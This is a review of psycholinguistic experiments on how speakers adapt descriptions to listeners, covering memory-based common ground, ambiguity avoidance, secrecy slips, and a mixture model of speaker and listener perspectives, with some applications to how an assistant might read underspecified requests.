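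They propose that speakers rely on ordinary memory, and that the person they are talking to acts as a reminder. If Alex often talks about birds with Oliver and never with Ned, then seeing Oliver will remind her of the names they use for particular birds. If she talks about movies with both of them, either one will remind her of movies, and she may not remember in time which friend heard what. On this account, a speaker can adjust from the start if the right memory comes to mind quickly, and will sound egocentric if it doesn't.

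A speaker has to remember what the listener knows and also choose words that fit that knowledge. Horton and Gerrig give the example of a speaker who mentions Jessica. A listener who has never met her may ask, "Who is Jessica?", while one who knows several people with that name may ask, "Which Jessica do you mean?" In the second case, the speaker was right that they both know her but said too little to identify her.

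Horton and Gerrig tested the memory account in *The impact of memory demands on audience design during language production* (2005). In each of 24 groups of three students, a director described picture cards to one matcher for four rounds and then to another for four more. The test cards were 16 pictures of dogs, birds, fish and frogs. In half of the groups, each matcher had whole categories, for example all the birds and dogs for one and all the fish and frogs for the other. In the other groups, each matcher had two animals from every category. Finally, the director described all 16 cards to each matcher separately. Half of the cards were new to that matcher, although the director had described all of them before.

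Horton and Gerrig looked for descriptions that the director had expanded. For example, one director told the first matcher about "the bird with the yellowish underbelly", and told the second about "the skinny long bird with the yellowish spotted underbelly". They counted an expansion only if the new words came before or within the old description, because words added at the end might be a response to a matcher who hadn't yet said "okay".

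| How the matchers' cards were divided | Reworded when the card was new to the matcher | Reworded when the matcher knew the card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole categories | 57% | 35% |
| Every category split | 44% | 36% |

Directors in both kinds of group reworded cards that were new to the matcher more often than familiar ones. The gap was 22 percentage points when each matcher had whole categories, but only 8 when every category was split between the matchers. Directors seem to have wanted to adjust in both cases, but found it harder to remember which matcher had seen a particular dog than which had seen all the dogs.

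The directors with split categories also didn't take extra time to remember. Nobody hurried them, but directors in both kinds of group waited about 2.3 seconds on average before the first informative word. Horton and Gerrig believe that the directors with split categories could have done better by stopping to think about each card. People sometimes do this in conversation, as when a speaker in a recorded phone call mentions a friend and then says, "I'm trying to think if you had ever met this guy." The directors may not have bothered because a confused matcher could always ask.

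The experiment is good evidence that speakers adjust more when they have less to remember, but weaker evidence that the matcher acted as a reminder. A director could have noted that this matcher had never had the fish cards and applied that as a rule to all four. Such a rule is close to Galati and Brennan's one-bit model, with one yes-or-no fact for each category, so the result fits both their model and the reminder proposal.

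*Testing a memory-based view of common ground?*, another University of Edinburgh teaching page, describes how Horton (2007) tested more directly whether a partner acts as a reminder. Participants first completed words such as "banjo" from clues that different partners gave them. Later they named pictures, and they said "banjo" faster if the partner who had given that clue was in the room, even though that partner had no part in the naming task. But saying a word sooner is different from choosing it because the listener will understand it.

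The same page describes an experiment by Horton and Spieler (2007) with younger and older adults. The younger speakers gave shorter descriptions to partners who already knew the objects, while the older speakers gave fairly long ones to everybody. We would expect this if adjustment depends on memory, which often declines with age, though the two groups may differ in other ways too. The older speakers' descriptions also show that speakers who don't adjust won't necessarily say too little, since they may treat every listener as new.

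O'Shea (2017) raises the most serious doubts about the memory account in *Is Retrieval Fluency a Heuristic in Audience Design?*, a doctoral thesis with three experiments. In the third experiment, directors learned to describe objects to one of two matchers over a webcam. O'Shea then sometimes showed them one matcher while they were talking to the other. If the sight of a partner brings back old descriptions, directors who saw the familiar face should have repeated those descriptions more often, even where they no longer fitted. O'Shea found no evidence that they did.

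That result counts against the idea that a partner's face works as a reminder. But it doesn't support the view that speakers work out what each listener knows, because which matcher the directors believed they were talking to made no significant difference either. In all three experiments, directors often reused descriptions that no longer suited the objects. O'Shea takes this as clear evidence that they relied on memory, though apparently more for the phrase than for the person. Gann's speakers had fallen back on routine phrases in much the same way. A lack of evidence for an effect doesn't prove that there is none, and a face on a screen may remind people less than a person in the room would.

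Horton and Brennan take a middle position in their later paper. They argue that simple links between objects and names can't explain how people return to old pacts with old partners, so speakers must remember something about what the partner knows or how the partner sees things. But they expect this information to be fairly simple, and think speakers recall it like any other memory, without a separate stage for checking common ground.

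### When speakers are likely to adjust

Listeners help speakers adjust by showing what they have understood. Clark and Krych (2004) found that directors often changed what they were saying partway through, with precise timing, in response to their partner. Holler and Kuhlen describe storytellers who add a detail or hurry the ending after looking at a friend's face, according to *Why conversation is more like a dance than an exchange of words* (2026), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary of their review. A person typing a request gets no such feedback until they have sent it.

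Speakers can also learn during a conversation that they need to adjust. In *Speakers' experiences and audience design*, an earlier experiment with two matchers, Horton and Gerrig (2002) found that directors adjusted their descriptions more the second time they changed partners than the first. They argue that speakers have to realize that they need to adjust, and then resist repeating the short phrase that worked before. Speakers who have never seen a listener struggle may not do either of these things.

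Feedback doesn't improve everything. In *Speaker-centred syntax in dialogue*, speakers tended to put things they already knew about early in the sentence, whether or not the listener knew about them. They did the same in a second experiment where listeners could interact with them more freely. This seems to conflict with Lockridge and Brennan's finding that speakers mentioned the ice pick earlier to listeners without pictures. Speakers may make more effort to include a detail the listener couldn't guess, such as the ice pick, than to choose a helpful word order, because listeners can usually cope with an unhelpful one.

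Lockridge, Brennan, Galati, Horton and Gerrig did the main experiments described here at one university, Stony Brook, and O'Shea, working in Glasgow, did not find that speakers adapted to their partners. Both are reasons for some caution about how widely the results hold. However, Do and colleagues' butterfly experiment, from the University of Pennsylvania, also suggests that speakers consider what the listener has seen.

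In *Two Minds, One Dialog*, Brennan, Galati and Kuhlen (2010) claim only that people adjust to a partner early "under some circumstances". Early adjustment seems most likely when a real partner lacks something, feedback makes the lack noticeable, and the difference is simple and known to the speaker beforehand. Ferreira's account would also lead us to expect the last condition, since it allows facts known in advance to shape the first pass at an utterance. Speakers who know only that their listener has no picture will often mention the ice pick in time. If they have to remember which of several people saw which pictures, they are more likely to say whatever comes to mind first.

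## Ambiguous names and sentences that speakers fail to avoid

A speaker can know exactly what the listener has seen and still choose words that have two meanings. One of Grice's maxims is to avoid ambiguity, and he thought speakers would have to go out of their way to break it. Wasow argues in *Ambiguity Avoidance is Overrated* that Grice can't have realized how common ambiguity is. A program for analyzing grammar found 455 possible structures for "List sales of the products produced in 1973 with the products produced in 1972." People rarely notice such alternatives in ordinary conversation. If speakers overlook them too, they may make ambiguous requests even when they haven't misjudged the listener.

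### A bat beside another bat

Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005) tested which ambiguities speakers avoid in *How do speakers avoid ambiguous linguistic expressions?* Speakers saw a few line drawings at a time and described them so that a listener could pick them out. For example, a flying bat might appear beside a goat, a baseball bat, or a second, larger flying bat. The word "bat" alone is enough to identify the flying bat beside the goat, but in the other two displays it fits two objects.

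When two flying bats were in view, speakers almost always added a detail that told them apart. When a flying bat appeared with a baseball bat, they often just said "bat", and they avoided the plain name only slightly more than when the other object was a goat. Levy (2023) points out in the lecture slides *Language Production I* that speakers have to detect an ambiguity before they can deliberately avoid it. They seem worse at detecting one that arises only because two different things share a name.

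Speakers did notice the ambiguity once they had said "bat". When they described both objects, they consistently avoided using the word again for the second one. But knowing they would describe the second object next did not make them more careful with the first.

In one experiment, some speakers had a real listener who had to put the pictures in order, while others only imagined one. Those with a real listener said plain "bat" less often, even beside the goat, where "bat" was already clear. One speaker described "the animal bat with its wings open", although "animal bat" would have been enough. A real listener apparently made people give more detail without making them much better at seeing where they needed it. This fits Kuhlen and Brennan's view that the listener affects what speakers do, but it also means that a long description is poor evidence that the speaker noticed an ambiguity.

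Speakers who see two flying bats nearly always say which one they mean, so a plain "bat" suggests that the speaker has only one flying bat in mind. It is much weaker evidence of whether a baseball bat is also in view, because speakers often use the plain name whether or not one is there.

Rabagliati and Robertson (2017) later found similar results in *How do children learn to avoid referential ambiguity?*, which tracked people's eyes as they named pictures. Liu, Sorace and Smith report in *Do bilinguals avoid ambiguity?* that adults had about four seconds to look at the pictures first, but made extra glances between the two bats only after they had spoken. Children also checked their descriptions afterwards, though they rarely corrected them. Rabagliati and Robertson suggest that this late checking may teach children to look for ambiguities before they speak.

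Liu and colleagues tried a version of the task with 47 speakers of Mandarin, in which *fensi* can mean a celebrity's fans or glass noodles. Participants used the expected name about half the time, and no less often when the other picture with that name was present. However, they were speaking to a picture of Mickey Mouse and were told to use a single word, so they had little reason or room to add detail. This makes the result weaker evidence than the bat experiments.

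### An optional word that would prevent a misreading

Some ambiguities last only a moment. In "The coach knew you missed practice", a listener may briefly take "you" to be the person the coach knew, until they hear "missed". Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence. Saying "that" after "knew" would prevent the misreading. If speakers used "that" for this purpose, they would say it more often before "you" than before "she", because "she" can't be the object of "knew".

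Ferreira and Dell (2000), in *Effect of ambiguity and lexical availability on syntactic and lexical production*, had people say sentences from memory and found no tendency to add "that" where it would prevent a misreading. Speakers may instead use "that" to gain time, as they do with "um". On an account that Levy describes, people say whatever words they have ready, and stall if the next part isn't ready yet. In "This is the family that Micah feeds", saying "that" can be a way to stall.

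Perhaps speakers could prevent these misreadings but don't think it's worth the effort, since the listener usually recovers within a word or two. In *Avoid Ambiguity! (If You Can)*, Ferreira (2006) tested whether people can avoid garden paths when asked to. Forty people rewrote sentences such as "The team defeated in the Super Bowl vowed revenge the next season." Readers may at first think the team defeated another one, but adding "that was" before "defeated" prevents this misreading. With "beaten" instead of "defeated", the sentence is clear without the extra words. Ferreira pointed out the optional words and asked people to include them only where they made a sentence easier to understand.

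People included the extra words in 59.0% of sentences with verbs like "defeated" and 55.3% of sentences with verbs like "beaten". The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to 0.4 percentage points in a later experiment with 48 people. Yet verbs like "defeated" did create ambiguity. When Ferreira gave another 40 people only openings such as "The team defeated...", they treated the team as the winner in 63% of their continuations, compared with 3% for verbs like "beaten".

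The later experiment also varied how tempting the wrong reading was. People included the extra words in 63.2% of sentences with subjects like "the winning team", which sounds like a team that defeated somebody, and in 58.5% with subjects like "the losing team". Ferreira takes this as tentative evidence that people are more sensitive to world knowledge than to a verb's form. But the difference was marginally significant, and it came almost entirely from sentences with verbs like "beaten", which weren't ambiguous. People may have been responding to an odd combination of ideas without noticing any ambiguity.

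### When speakers do avoid ambiguity

Haywood, Pickering and Branigan (2005), in *Do Speakers Avoid Ambiguities During Dialogue?*, found that speakers do avoid some ambiguities. Pairs of participants took turns telling each other how to move objects around a grid. "Put the penguin in the cup on the plate" can mean that the penguin is already in the cup and should go on the plate, or that it should go into a cup that is on the plate. Adding "that's" before "in the cup" or "on the plate" removes the ambiguity. Speakers added it more often when the objects on the grid allowed both moves than when they allowed only one.

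Haywood, Pickering and Branigan emphasize that their participants swapped roles on every turn, unlike those in earlier studies. Each speaker had just been a listener and may have puzzled over a similar instruction. Speakers could also see on the grid the two moves that an ambiguous instruction could describe, whereas Ferreira and Dell's speakers saw nothing that showed them the wrong reading of "The coach knew you".

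However, seeing both possibilities doesn't seem to be enough to make speakers avoid ambiguity. Kraljic and Brennan (2005) used instructions such as "put the dog in the basket on the star" and found that speakers didn't add more words when the display allowed both readings. Swapping roles could explain why Haywood, Pickering and Branigan's speakers did better, but comparing experiments by different teams can't establish that. A direct test would use the same grid and instructions and vary only whether people swap roles.

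Noticing the second reading also affects how speakers say a sentence. Levy describes an experiment by Snedeker and Trueswell (2003) in which speakers told listeners to "tap the frog with the flower". The experimenter had shown the speaker which meaning was intended, either using the flower to tap the frog or tapping a frog that was holding a flower. When the scene made both readings obvious, speakers used rhythm and pauses to indicate which they meant. They did this much less in a second experiment, where speaker and listener had different scenes and the ambiguity was harder for the speaker to spot.

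In *Seeing the moose with binoculars*, Ferrell and Rohde also found that speakers could often avoid ambiguity in practice. They had 80 people listen to a short story with several ambiguous sentences and watch a cartoon that showed what each one meant. For "Zainab saw a moose with binoculars", for example, the cartoon might show a moose that had binoculars. People then retold the story to someone who hadn't seen the cartoon, and removed the ambiguity 73.9% of the time.

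Ferrell and Rohde compare this with a chance level of 50%, but nobody knows how often people would reword these sentences if they weren't trying to be clear. Someone who has just seen a moose with binoculars may say that the moose had binoculars because that's the memorable part. The bat experiments handled this problem better, because the goat display showed how often speakers gave extra detail when they didn't need to. Still, Ferrell and Rohde's result makes sense if seeing a meaning acted out helps people put it into words that fit only that meaning.

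### What a speaker knows before finding the words

Ferreira's 2019 framework tries to explain why speakers handle some ambiguities well and others badly. Suppose a professor has to tell an applicant that he hasn't got into her graduate program, and she wants to spare his feelings. With that goal in mind, she chooses the ideas to express, which Ferreira calls the message. She then finds words and a sentence structure for the message, and finally works out how to pronounce them. Ferreira assumes that people can deliberately control only the choice of message and the way they say the words aloud, and that finding the words is more or less automatic.

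Ferreira calls a single trip through these stages feedforward production. It can suit the listener if the speaker already knows something relevant, such as that the listener is a child. It can also follow habits that link certain meanings to certain wordings. For example, Japanese speakers often leave out *-o*, the marker for a verb's object, in casual speech. Kurumada and Jaeger (2015) found that speakers included it more often in sentences like "the teacher saw the student" than in ones like "the teacher saw the fire engine". The marker is more useful in the first sentence, because a student could have done the seeing. Speakers know they are talking about a person before they look for words, so a habit can depend on that.

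The same reasoning explains why speakers fail to avoid the ambiguous name "bat". Before finding any words, the speaker has in mind a winged animal and a piece of sports equipment, which are easy to tell apart. They clash only because both are called "bat", and the speaker doesn't retrieve that name until after choosing the message. To avoid the clash on the first pass, the speaker would need to know the animal's name before deciding which name to look for, and would also need the name of the baseball bat, even if nobody had asked them to describe it. By contrast, a difference in size between two flying bats is visible from the start, so "small" can be part of the message. Garden paths are hard to avoid for the same reason as ambiguous names, since they depend on the particular sentence and speakers can't detect them before they have at least a rough version of it.

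Speakers can catch these problems with a slower check, which Ferreira calls recurrent processing. While the professor looks for words, a separate process quickly produces a rough version of what she is about to say. She interprets this version as the applicant would and compares its likely effect with the effect she wants. If the rough version is "scores are too low", she predicts it will hurt him, so she changes the message and says he is "not a good fit".

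Ferreira borrowed the idea of a quick prediction from theories of how people control their movements. In older theories of monitoring, speakers check the words they have planned, which could hold up every sentence. A rough prediction should be faster because it can leave out details that don't affect the meaning, such as the *-s* in "the cat meows". This argument is about efficiency and doesn't show that people have a second process. Even the faster check takes time and effort, and Ferreira uses this to explain why speakers in a hurry mentioned sizes that only mattered from their own side of the screen.

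The framework offers a compromise in the dispute over timing. Speakers can adjust early to what they have in mind before they start looking for words, but they need a later check for problems that depend on the words. It's sometimes hard to say whether speakers can use a fact early or need the later check. Horton and Keysar's speakers knew in advance what the listener could see, yet Ferreira says they needed the slower check to use that knowledge. Ferreira also says that speakers can use the difference between a familiar and a new matcher on the first pass. This may be because people have more practice with new listeners than with half-hidden screens, but that is hard to establish without measuring the practice.

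### Learning from a listener's mistakes

Speakers can also learn from the difference between the effect they predict their words will have and the effect they intend. After the professor has rejected "scores are too low" once, she may think of "not a good fit" straight away the next time, without needing the slow correction.

Ferreira supports this with an experiment by Buz, Tanenhaus and Jaeger (2016). Directors working over the internet saw three printed words and read one aloud for a matcher that the experimenters had simulated. The word might be "pig", shown with either the similar-sounding "big" or an unrelated word such as "heart". Some directors got no feedback, some learned that the matcher was always right, and some learned that the matcher sometimes chose the similar word by mistake.

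All three groups pronounced "pig" more distinctly when "big" was on the screen, and directors whose matcher made mistakes did this most. Those who heard only of successes did it about as much as those who heard nothing, so the errors seem to have prompted the extra clarity. Ferreira notes that directors could have adopted the clearer pronunciation deliberately, but says the evidence from Buz and colleagues points to a less conscious kind of learning.

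These directors were much better at anticipating confusion than the people naming bats. They had read all the words silently before they knew which one to say, and they could see from the spelling that "pig" and "big" were similar. The framework therefore predicts that the effect should mostly disappear if pictures replace the words and directors can't name them silently first. The experiment measured how clearly people spoke, so it doesn't show that feedback would teach them to choose a different word.

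### What would count against the framework

Time pressure provides another test of the framework. Kurumada and Jaeger also found that speakers used *-o* more often for unlikely events, such as a criminal arresting a police officer, which listeners might otherwise take to be the officer arresting the criminal. Ferreira thinks speakers need the slower check to realize that an event will sound implausible, so hurrying them or giving them something else to remember should weaken this effect. The same pressure should have little effect on the difference between students and fire engines, which depends on a habit. If the effect of unlikely events were just as strong under pressure, the framework couldn't explain it.

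The test works only if we know that people judge plausibility after they have some words to check. In the earlier copy-editing study, Ferreira suggested almost the opposite, that people probably consult their knowledge of the world before or while they form a sentence. If so, an effect that survived time pressure would only show that plausibility is among the things speakers know at the start. To give the prediction a real chance of failing, researchers would need to measure independently what people know before they begin looking for words.

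### Ambiguity in written requests

People who type a request can reread it before sending it, so they should have time for the slower check, but the copy-editing study suggests that having time isn't enough. Its participants had each sentence in front of them and knew which words might help, yet they didn't put those words where the verb was ambiguous.

Studies of published writing have produced mixed results on whether writers use "that" to prevent misreadings. Ferreira reports that Elsness (1984) found extra uses of "that" in sentences like "The newspaper reported yesterday the politician had lied", where either the report or the lie could have happened yesterday. But the same writers were no more likely to use "that" before "you" than before "she", even though only "you" can be misread as the object of the preceding verb. Temperley (2003) examined the same collection of texts and concluded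 that writers do use "that" to prevent some misreadings. The collection included books, periodicals and government documents, which often go through several drafts, unlike most messages to an assistant.

Suppose someone who has a colleague called Jordan types, "Send me everything we have on Jordan", meaning the country. The colleague may not come to mind at all, because the country and the colleague are as different as the two kinds of bat. Rereading the message may not help, since the writer already knows which Jordan they mean and probably feels that the message is clear. Speakers noticed that "bat" was ambiguous when they had to name the second one, but this message mentions only one Jordan. An assistant that can search the person's files will find both, and may be the first to notice the ambiguity.

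When a name or sentence has two meanings, an assistant should be more cautious about concluding that the writer considered both and thought the choice was obvious. That conclusion is safer for differences that people notice before they choose their words. Someone who can see two versions of a report will probably specify which one they want. If they write only "the report", they may well have just one in mind, even if the assistant can see two.

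## Objects only the speaker can see

Someone who can see two versions of a report may say which one they want even if the listener can see only one. The listener doesn't need the extra detail, but can learn from it that a second version exists. Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira (2006), in *Don't Talk About Pink Elephants!*, designed a game to study this kind of slip.

In *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* (Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues, 2018), a speaker described one of several shapes so that a listener could pick it out. Before each description, the speaker hid another shape from the listener. On the critical trials, the hidden shape differed from the target only in size. For example, the listener might see one triangle while the speaker also saw a larger one. "The triangle" was then enough to identify the target, and a speaker who said "the small triangle" revealed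 that the hidden shape was probably a bigger triangle. Both players earned points if the listener chose correctly, and the listener could earn more by guessing the hidden shape.

Wardlow Lane, Groisman and Ferreira told speakers half of the time to keep the hidden shape secret. Speakers said "small" more often when told to do this, which suggests that they couldn't control what their descriptions gave away. They didn't mention size when the hidden shape wasn't a triangle, so the word came from comparing the triangle they were describing with the hidden one.

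The instruction may have made things worse because trying to keep the larger triangle secret kept it on the speaker's mind. Damen and colleagues connect this with the psychologist Daniel Wegner's work on how efforts to control one's thoughts can backfire. Another possibility is that speakers never realized that "small" was a clue, but that would explain only why the instruction didn't help, not why it made things worse.

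### Paying speakers to keep the secret

One objection to the moving-shapes experiment was that speakers had little reason to drop an unneeded word. Wardlow Lane and Liersch (2012), in *Can you keep a secret?*, gave them one by offering money for keeping the hidden object secret. Speakers were most likely to reveal it when they were both told to keep it secret and offered money to do so. Wardlow Lane's doctoral dissertation, *Not saying what's on your mind*, describes a version in which the players acted as buyers and sellers, a more familiar setting for withholding information. Sellers still revealed the hidden object more often when they had been asked and paid not to.

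These speakers had money at stake, so a lack of incentive doesn't explain their slips. But the money rewarded secrecy, which gave them another reason to think about the hidden object. A reward for being easy to understand might direct a speaker's attention to the listener instead, so the result doesn't show that people who try harder to be clear will do worse.

In *Speaker-external versus speaker-internal forces on utterance form*, Wardlow Lane and Ferreira (2008) set the salience of the private object (the internal pressure) against the risk that the listener would misunderstand a description that referred to it (the external pressure). Speakers referred to the private object more often when it stood out to them, even though this could make communication fail. Wardlow Lane's dissertation concludes that the best way to avoid mentioning something is to avoid thinking about it.

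In that study, the target was hidden from the listener on some of the other trials, as Vanlangendonck and colleagues noticed when they planned their own. Speakers therefore couldn't always treat private objects as irrelevant, which may have made those objects harder to ignore.

Later work by Kaland and colleagues, which Damen and colleagues describe, suggests that how much a feature stands out depends on what the object is compared with, as well as on the object itself. Speakers were more likely to say "small triangle" when the hidden object was a big triangle than when it was a big square. But they were no more likely to mention that a triangle was blue when the hidden object was a red triangle than when it was a red square, probably because color stands out without any comparison. A listener trying to guess the hidden object should therefore pay more attention to an unneeded "small" than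 to an unneeded "blue".

Damen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to remind speakers of what their listener can see. In the first of their two experiments, 90 pairs of Dutch-speaking students played a similar game. Before describing a figure, a third of the speakers had to select the three figures their listener could see. Another third selected the four they could see themselves, and the rest answered no question. Speakers who had just selected the listener's figures still referred to the hidden one, so they can't have lacked the information. Speakers who said they had considered the listener gave away less, but those who noticed they were doing well may also have been more likely to report this.

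### Combining two points of view

Speakers in these games only partly adjusted to the listener. Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller (2016), in *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, proposed that people normally choose descriptions this way, always weighing both their own point of view and the listener's.

Their experiment used objects that looked like one thing but worked as another, such as a crayon in the shape of a Lego brick. For 40 speakers, the experimenter demonstrated the crayon in front of both partners. For another 40, the listener (a confederate) faced away and wore headphones, so only the speaker learned what it was. The speaker then had to ask for a different object, which might be an ordinary crayon.

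When both partners knew about the disguised crayon, speakers added a detail such as "longish" to distinguish the two crayons 92% of the time. When the listener took the disguised crayon for a brick, "the crayon" was enough, but speakers still added a detail 65% of the time. The right baseline for that figure is 26%, the rate at which the same group added a detail when an unrelated object replaced the disguised crayon. So speakers adjusted, but much less than the listener's point of view would have allowed.

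Mozuraitis and colleagues described this with a mixture formula:

P(words | object) = P(words | object, speaker's view) × P(speaker's view) + P(words | object, listener's view) × P(listener's view)

The first factor in each product is the probability of the wording if only that person's view counted. The second is the weight given to that view, and the two weights add up to 1. A weight of 1 on the listener's view means the speaker adjusts completely to the listener, and a weight of 0 means the speaker is fully egocentric.

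Based on the listener's view alone, the chance that a speaker adds a detail when naming the ordinary crayon is 26%. To estimate the chance based on the speaker's view, Mozuraitis and colleagues added 74 percentage points, for a total of 100%. A second crayon had raised the rate by that amount when both partners knew about it. With weights of 0.47 on the listener's view and 0.53 on the speaker's, the formula gives 0.53 × 100% + 0.47 × 26%, or about 65%, which matches the observed rate.

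A single weight can always be chosen to match a single rate, so Mozuraitis and colleagues also required it to fit a second one, from trials in which the speaker asked for an ordinary Lego brick and the listener took the disguised crayon for another brick. The second rate is a weak test of the formula because the chance of an added detail is 84% from the speaker's view and 89% from the listener's, so every possible weight predicts a rate between the two. Speakers added a detail 94% of the time. The prediction falls within the margin of error, but the weight is determined almost entirely by the crayon trials.

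The journal version, *Modeling Reference Production as the Probabilistic Combination of Multiple Perspectives* (2018), reaches the same main conclusion, that neither view alone can explain what speakers said. Its abstract adds that speakers considered their partner's view more than their own. However, in *Modelling reference production using the simultaneity approach*, Heller and Stevenson (2018) report that the journal version's best-fitting weight on the partner's view was 0.48, slightly less than half. Weights from 0.26 to 0.64 were consistent with the data, so the experiment doesn't settle which view counted more.

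### A test with candles

Heller and Stevenson then tried the formula on data from Vanlangendonck and colleagues' full 2016 report of their eye-tracking experiment. The speaker and listener saw a set of objects as if from opposite sides of a shelving unit, and a dark background marked the objects that only the speaker could see.

In one kind of display, both partners saw a candle, but only the speaker saw a second, bigger one. "The small candle" would contain an unneeded word, but the listener would still find the candle. In the other kind, both partners saw two candles, and the speaker had to describe the smaller one while also seeing a third that was smaller still. To the speaker, this was "the medium candle", which could confuse a listener who saw only two. Vanlangendonck and colleagues also used control displays without a hidden candle to show how people describe the same candle when both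 partners see the same objects.

| Description that suits the listener | No extra candle | Extra candle that both can see | Extra candle that only the speaker can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "The candle" | 87.6% | 1.0% | 79.8% |
| "The small candle" | 97.3% | 1.4% | 89.9% |

Speakers mostly used the description that suited the listener, and the hidden candle reduced how often they did so by only 7 or 8 percentage points. Even when there was no other candle, they sometimes said more than "the candle". So some of the needless detail in such experiments has nothing to do with egocentrism, and counting every extra word as egocentric would exaggerate the problem.

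The best-fitting weight on the listener's view was 0.916. For the first kind of display, the formula gives 0.916 × 87.6% + 0.084 × 1.0%, or about 80%, and for the second it gives about 89%. Both figures are within a percentage point of what speakers did. This is a better test than the one with the crayon and the brick, because the two views lead to very different predictions in both displays.

It is surprising that one weight fits both. We would expect speakers to take more care when their own view could lead them to say something confusing, which would show up as a higher weight on the listener's view. Solving the formula separately for each display gives 0.91 where the extra word was harmless and 0.92 where it could mislead. Heller and Stevenson also fitted a weight for each of 18 speakers on one kind of display and used it to predict what that speaker did on the other. The predictions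 correlated with the observed rates at 0.985 in one direction and 0.932 in the other. (Correlations this high can depend on a few speakers who differ a lot from the rest.)

Heller and Stevenson conclude that speakers don't set the weight by asking whether the listener will find the object. That would be a problem for one form of the monitoring and adjustment model, in which the speaker's final check is whether the listener could identify the candle. Such a speaker should let "small" pass and catch "medium". But a speaker might instead check for any mismatch with common ground, however harmless. Horton and Keysar's unhurried speakers seem to have done something like this, because they dropped harmless size words. The analysis of individual speakers is less useful here because it left out two people who had corrected or edited more than 40% of their descriptions, and who may have relied most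 on a late check.

Heller and Stevenson had predicted that speakers would give the listener's view more weight here than in the crayon experiment. The dark background reminded speakers of what the listener couldn't see, whereas speakers with the disguised crayon had to remember a demonstration. Those speakers might also have suspected that the listener would work out what the crayon was. And it is easier to keep in mind that somebody hasn't seen an object than that they have a false belief about it, a distinction that Barr and colleagues also draw in their work on listeners. All three reasons are plausible, but the experiments differ in all three ways, so comparing them can't show which matters most. The two weights, 0.916 and 0.48, are also too far apart for an assistant to treat either as a fixed fact about people.

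### Degree instead of timing

The mixture formula changes the question from when speakers consider the listener to how much the listener's view affects their words. In these terms, Horton and Keysar's hurried speakers gave the listener's view no detectable weight, and the unhurried ones gave it more. Experiments that seemed to contradict each other may differ only in the size of this weight. This helps anyone interpreting what a speaker said, because they need to know how far the words reflect the listener's needs and can often ignore how the speaker arrived at them.

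But the formula doesn't show that speakers consider both views at the same time. A speaker who adopted the listener's view completely on 92% of occasions and forgot it on the rest would produce the same proportions of "the candle" and "the small candle". So would a speaker who always planned egocentrically but replaced the plan after a later check 92% of the time. In that case, the weight would measure how often the check succeeds. Deciding between these accounts requires evidence about what happens before the speaker talks.

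Some of that evidence comes from eye movements, and a little comes from brain imaging. In *Taking common ground into account* (2018), Vanlangendonck, Willems and Hagoort scanned 20 speakers while they played a version of the candle game. In some blocks, a listener outside the scanner had to find each object, and in others the speakers described objects only for themselves. Speakers looked at each display for three seconds before a red circle marked the target. Brain activity differed between the two kinds of block during those three seconds, before speakers could have started planning a description.

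Vanlangendonck, Willems and Hagoort suggest that speakers keep track of common ground continuously when they have a listener, which would make it available early enough to shape their first plan. However, speakers knew before each block whether anyone would be listening, so the difference between blocks with and without a listener could partly reflect being more alert in company. The difference also doesn't show that speakers used common ground when they chose their words. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people, responded most when speakers had to allow for what the listener couldn't see. This supports the idea that they were considering the listener, but doesn't show that they did so before making any egocentric plan.

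### Adding a word and leaving one out

In the triangle and candle games, egocentric speakers add a word that may be needless, like "small", or confusing, like "medium". An underspecified request instead lacks a word that the assistant needs, so the slips in these games are only indirect evidence about such requests.

The same habit could produce both overly detailed and overly brief descriptions. People who describe an object by comparing it with whatever else they have in mind will say too much when they see a similar object that the listener can't see, and too little when the listener knows of one they aren't thinking about. Suppose someone has worked on one spreadsheet all morning and types "fix the totals" to an assistant that can open three. The user is thinking of only one spreadsheet, so naming it seems pointless. If the user's own view always leads to the short request and the assistant's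 view never does, the formula predicts that the user will leave out the name 8% of the time with the candle weight and 52% with the crayon weight. The games don't show which rate is closer, or whether either applies.

The weight would have to carry over from adding unneeded words to leaving out needed ones, and it might not, because adding a word takes effort and omitting one saves it. Laziness can't explain why a speaker adds "small", but it can explain why a user writes only "fix the totals", even if the user is thinking about the assistant's perspective. But speakers sometimes add detail deliberately to help a listener who can see more than they can, and a user who does this will leave out less than the formula predicts.

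The user would also have to know what information the assistant lacks. Speakers in these games knew which objects the listener couldn't see, so a slip meant they had failed to use that knowledge. Someone who wrongly believes the assistant can see which spreadsheet is open may consider the assistant's view carefully and still write an incomplete request. Giving that view more weight wouldn't help, because the user is mistaken about what the assistant can see.

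Salience matters most when interpreting what a request leaves out. In the secrecy games, speakers mentioned the hidden object because it was on their minds. If people asking for help behave the same way, they should tend to mention what worries them and leave out what they take for granted. Someone anxious about cracking the ceiling will then probably say so when asking how to remove a hook. A user who doesn't mention the ceiling probably wasn't thinking about it, but may still care a great deal if it cracks.

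The disguised crayon provides a little direct evidence about omissions. Speakers asking for the ordinary Lego brick knew that the display contained only one real brick, but half of them had a listener who would think it contained two. That half needed to add a detail and did so 94% of the time, compared with 75% when both partners knew about the crayon. The same speakers often added a needless detail when they asked for the ordinary crayon, so people may be less likely to leave out what a listener needs than to add what a listener doesn't. But these speakers could see that the two objects looked alike, and the user with the spreadsheet has no such reminder.

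## How well speakers think they were understood

Someone who types "fix the totals" can add the name of the spreadsheet before sending the message, but only if they suspect the request is unclear. People seem not to suspect this often enough. Psychologists use the term "illusion of transparency" for the tendency to overestimate how obvious one's meaning is to others. The term also covers feelings. MacInnis, Mackinnon and MacIntyre (2010) apply it to nervous public speakers, who may believe the audience can see their anxiety when it often can't.

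In an unpublished study from 1990, Newton asked people to pick familiar songs from a list of 25 and tap out the rhythms for a listener. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but listeners named only 3 out of 120. The usual explanation is that tappers hear the tune in their heads while they tap, whereas listeners hear only knocks.

### Who had the gun?

In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), Keysar and Henly looked for the same illusion in speech. They recruited 40 pairs of people, mostly University of Chicago undergraduates, and gave each speaker 16 sentences to read to a listener. Twelve had an ambiguous structure, as in "Angela shot the man with the gun", where either Angela or the man could have the gun. The other four had an ambiguous word, such as "letter" in "The typist tried to read the letter without her glasses." Keysar and Henly told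 speakers which meaning to convey and warned them that the sentences were ambiguous. The speaker faced the listener while reading, then immediately turned around to avoid picking up clues from the listener's expression. The listener chose a meaning, and the speaker judged whether the listener had understood.

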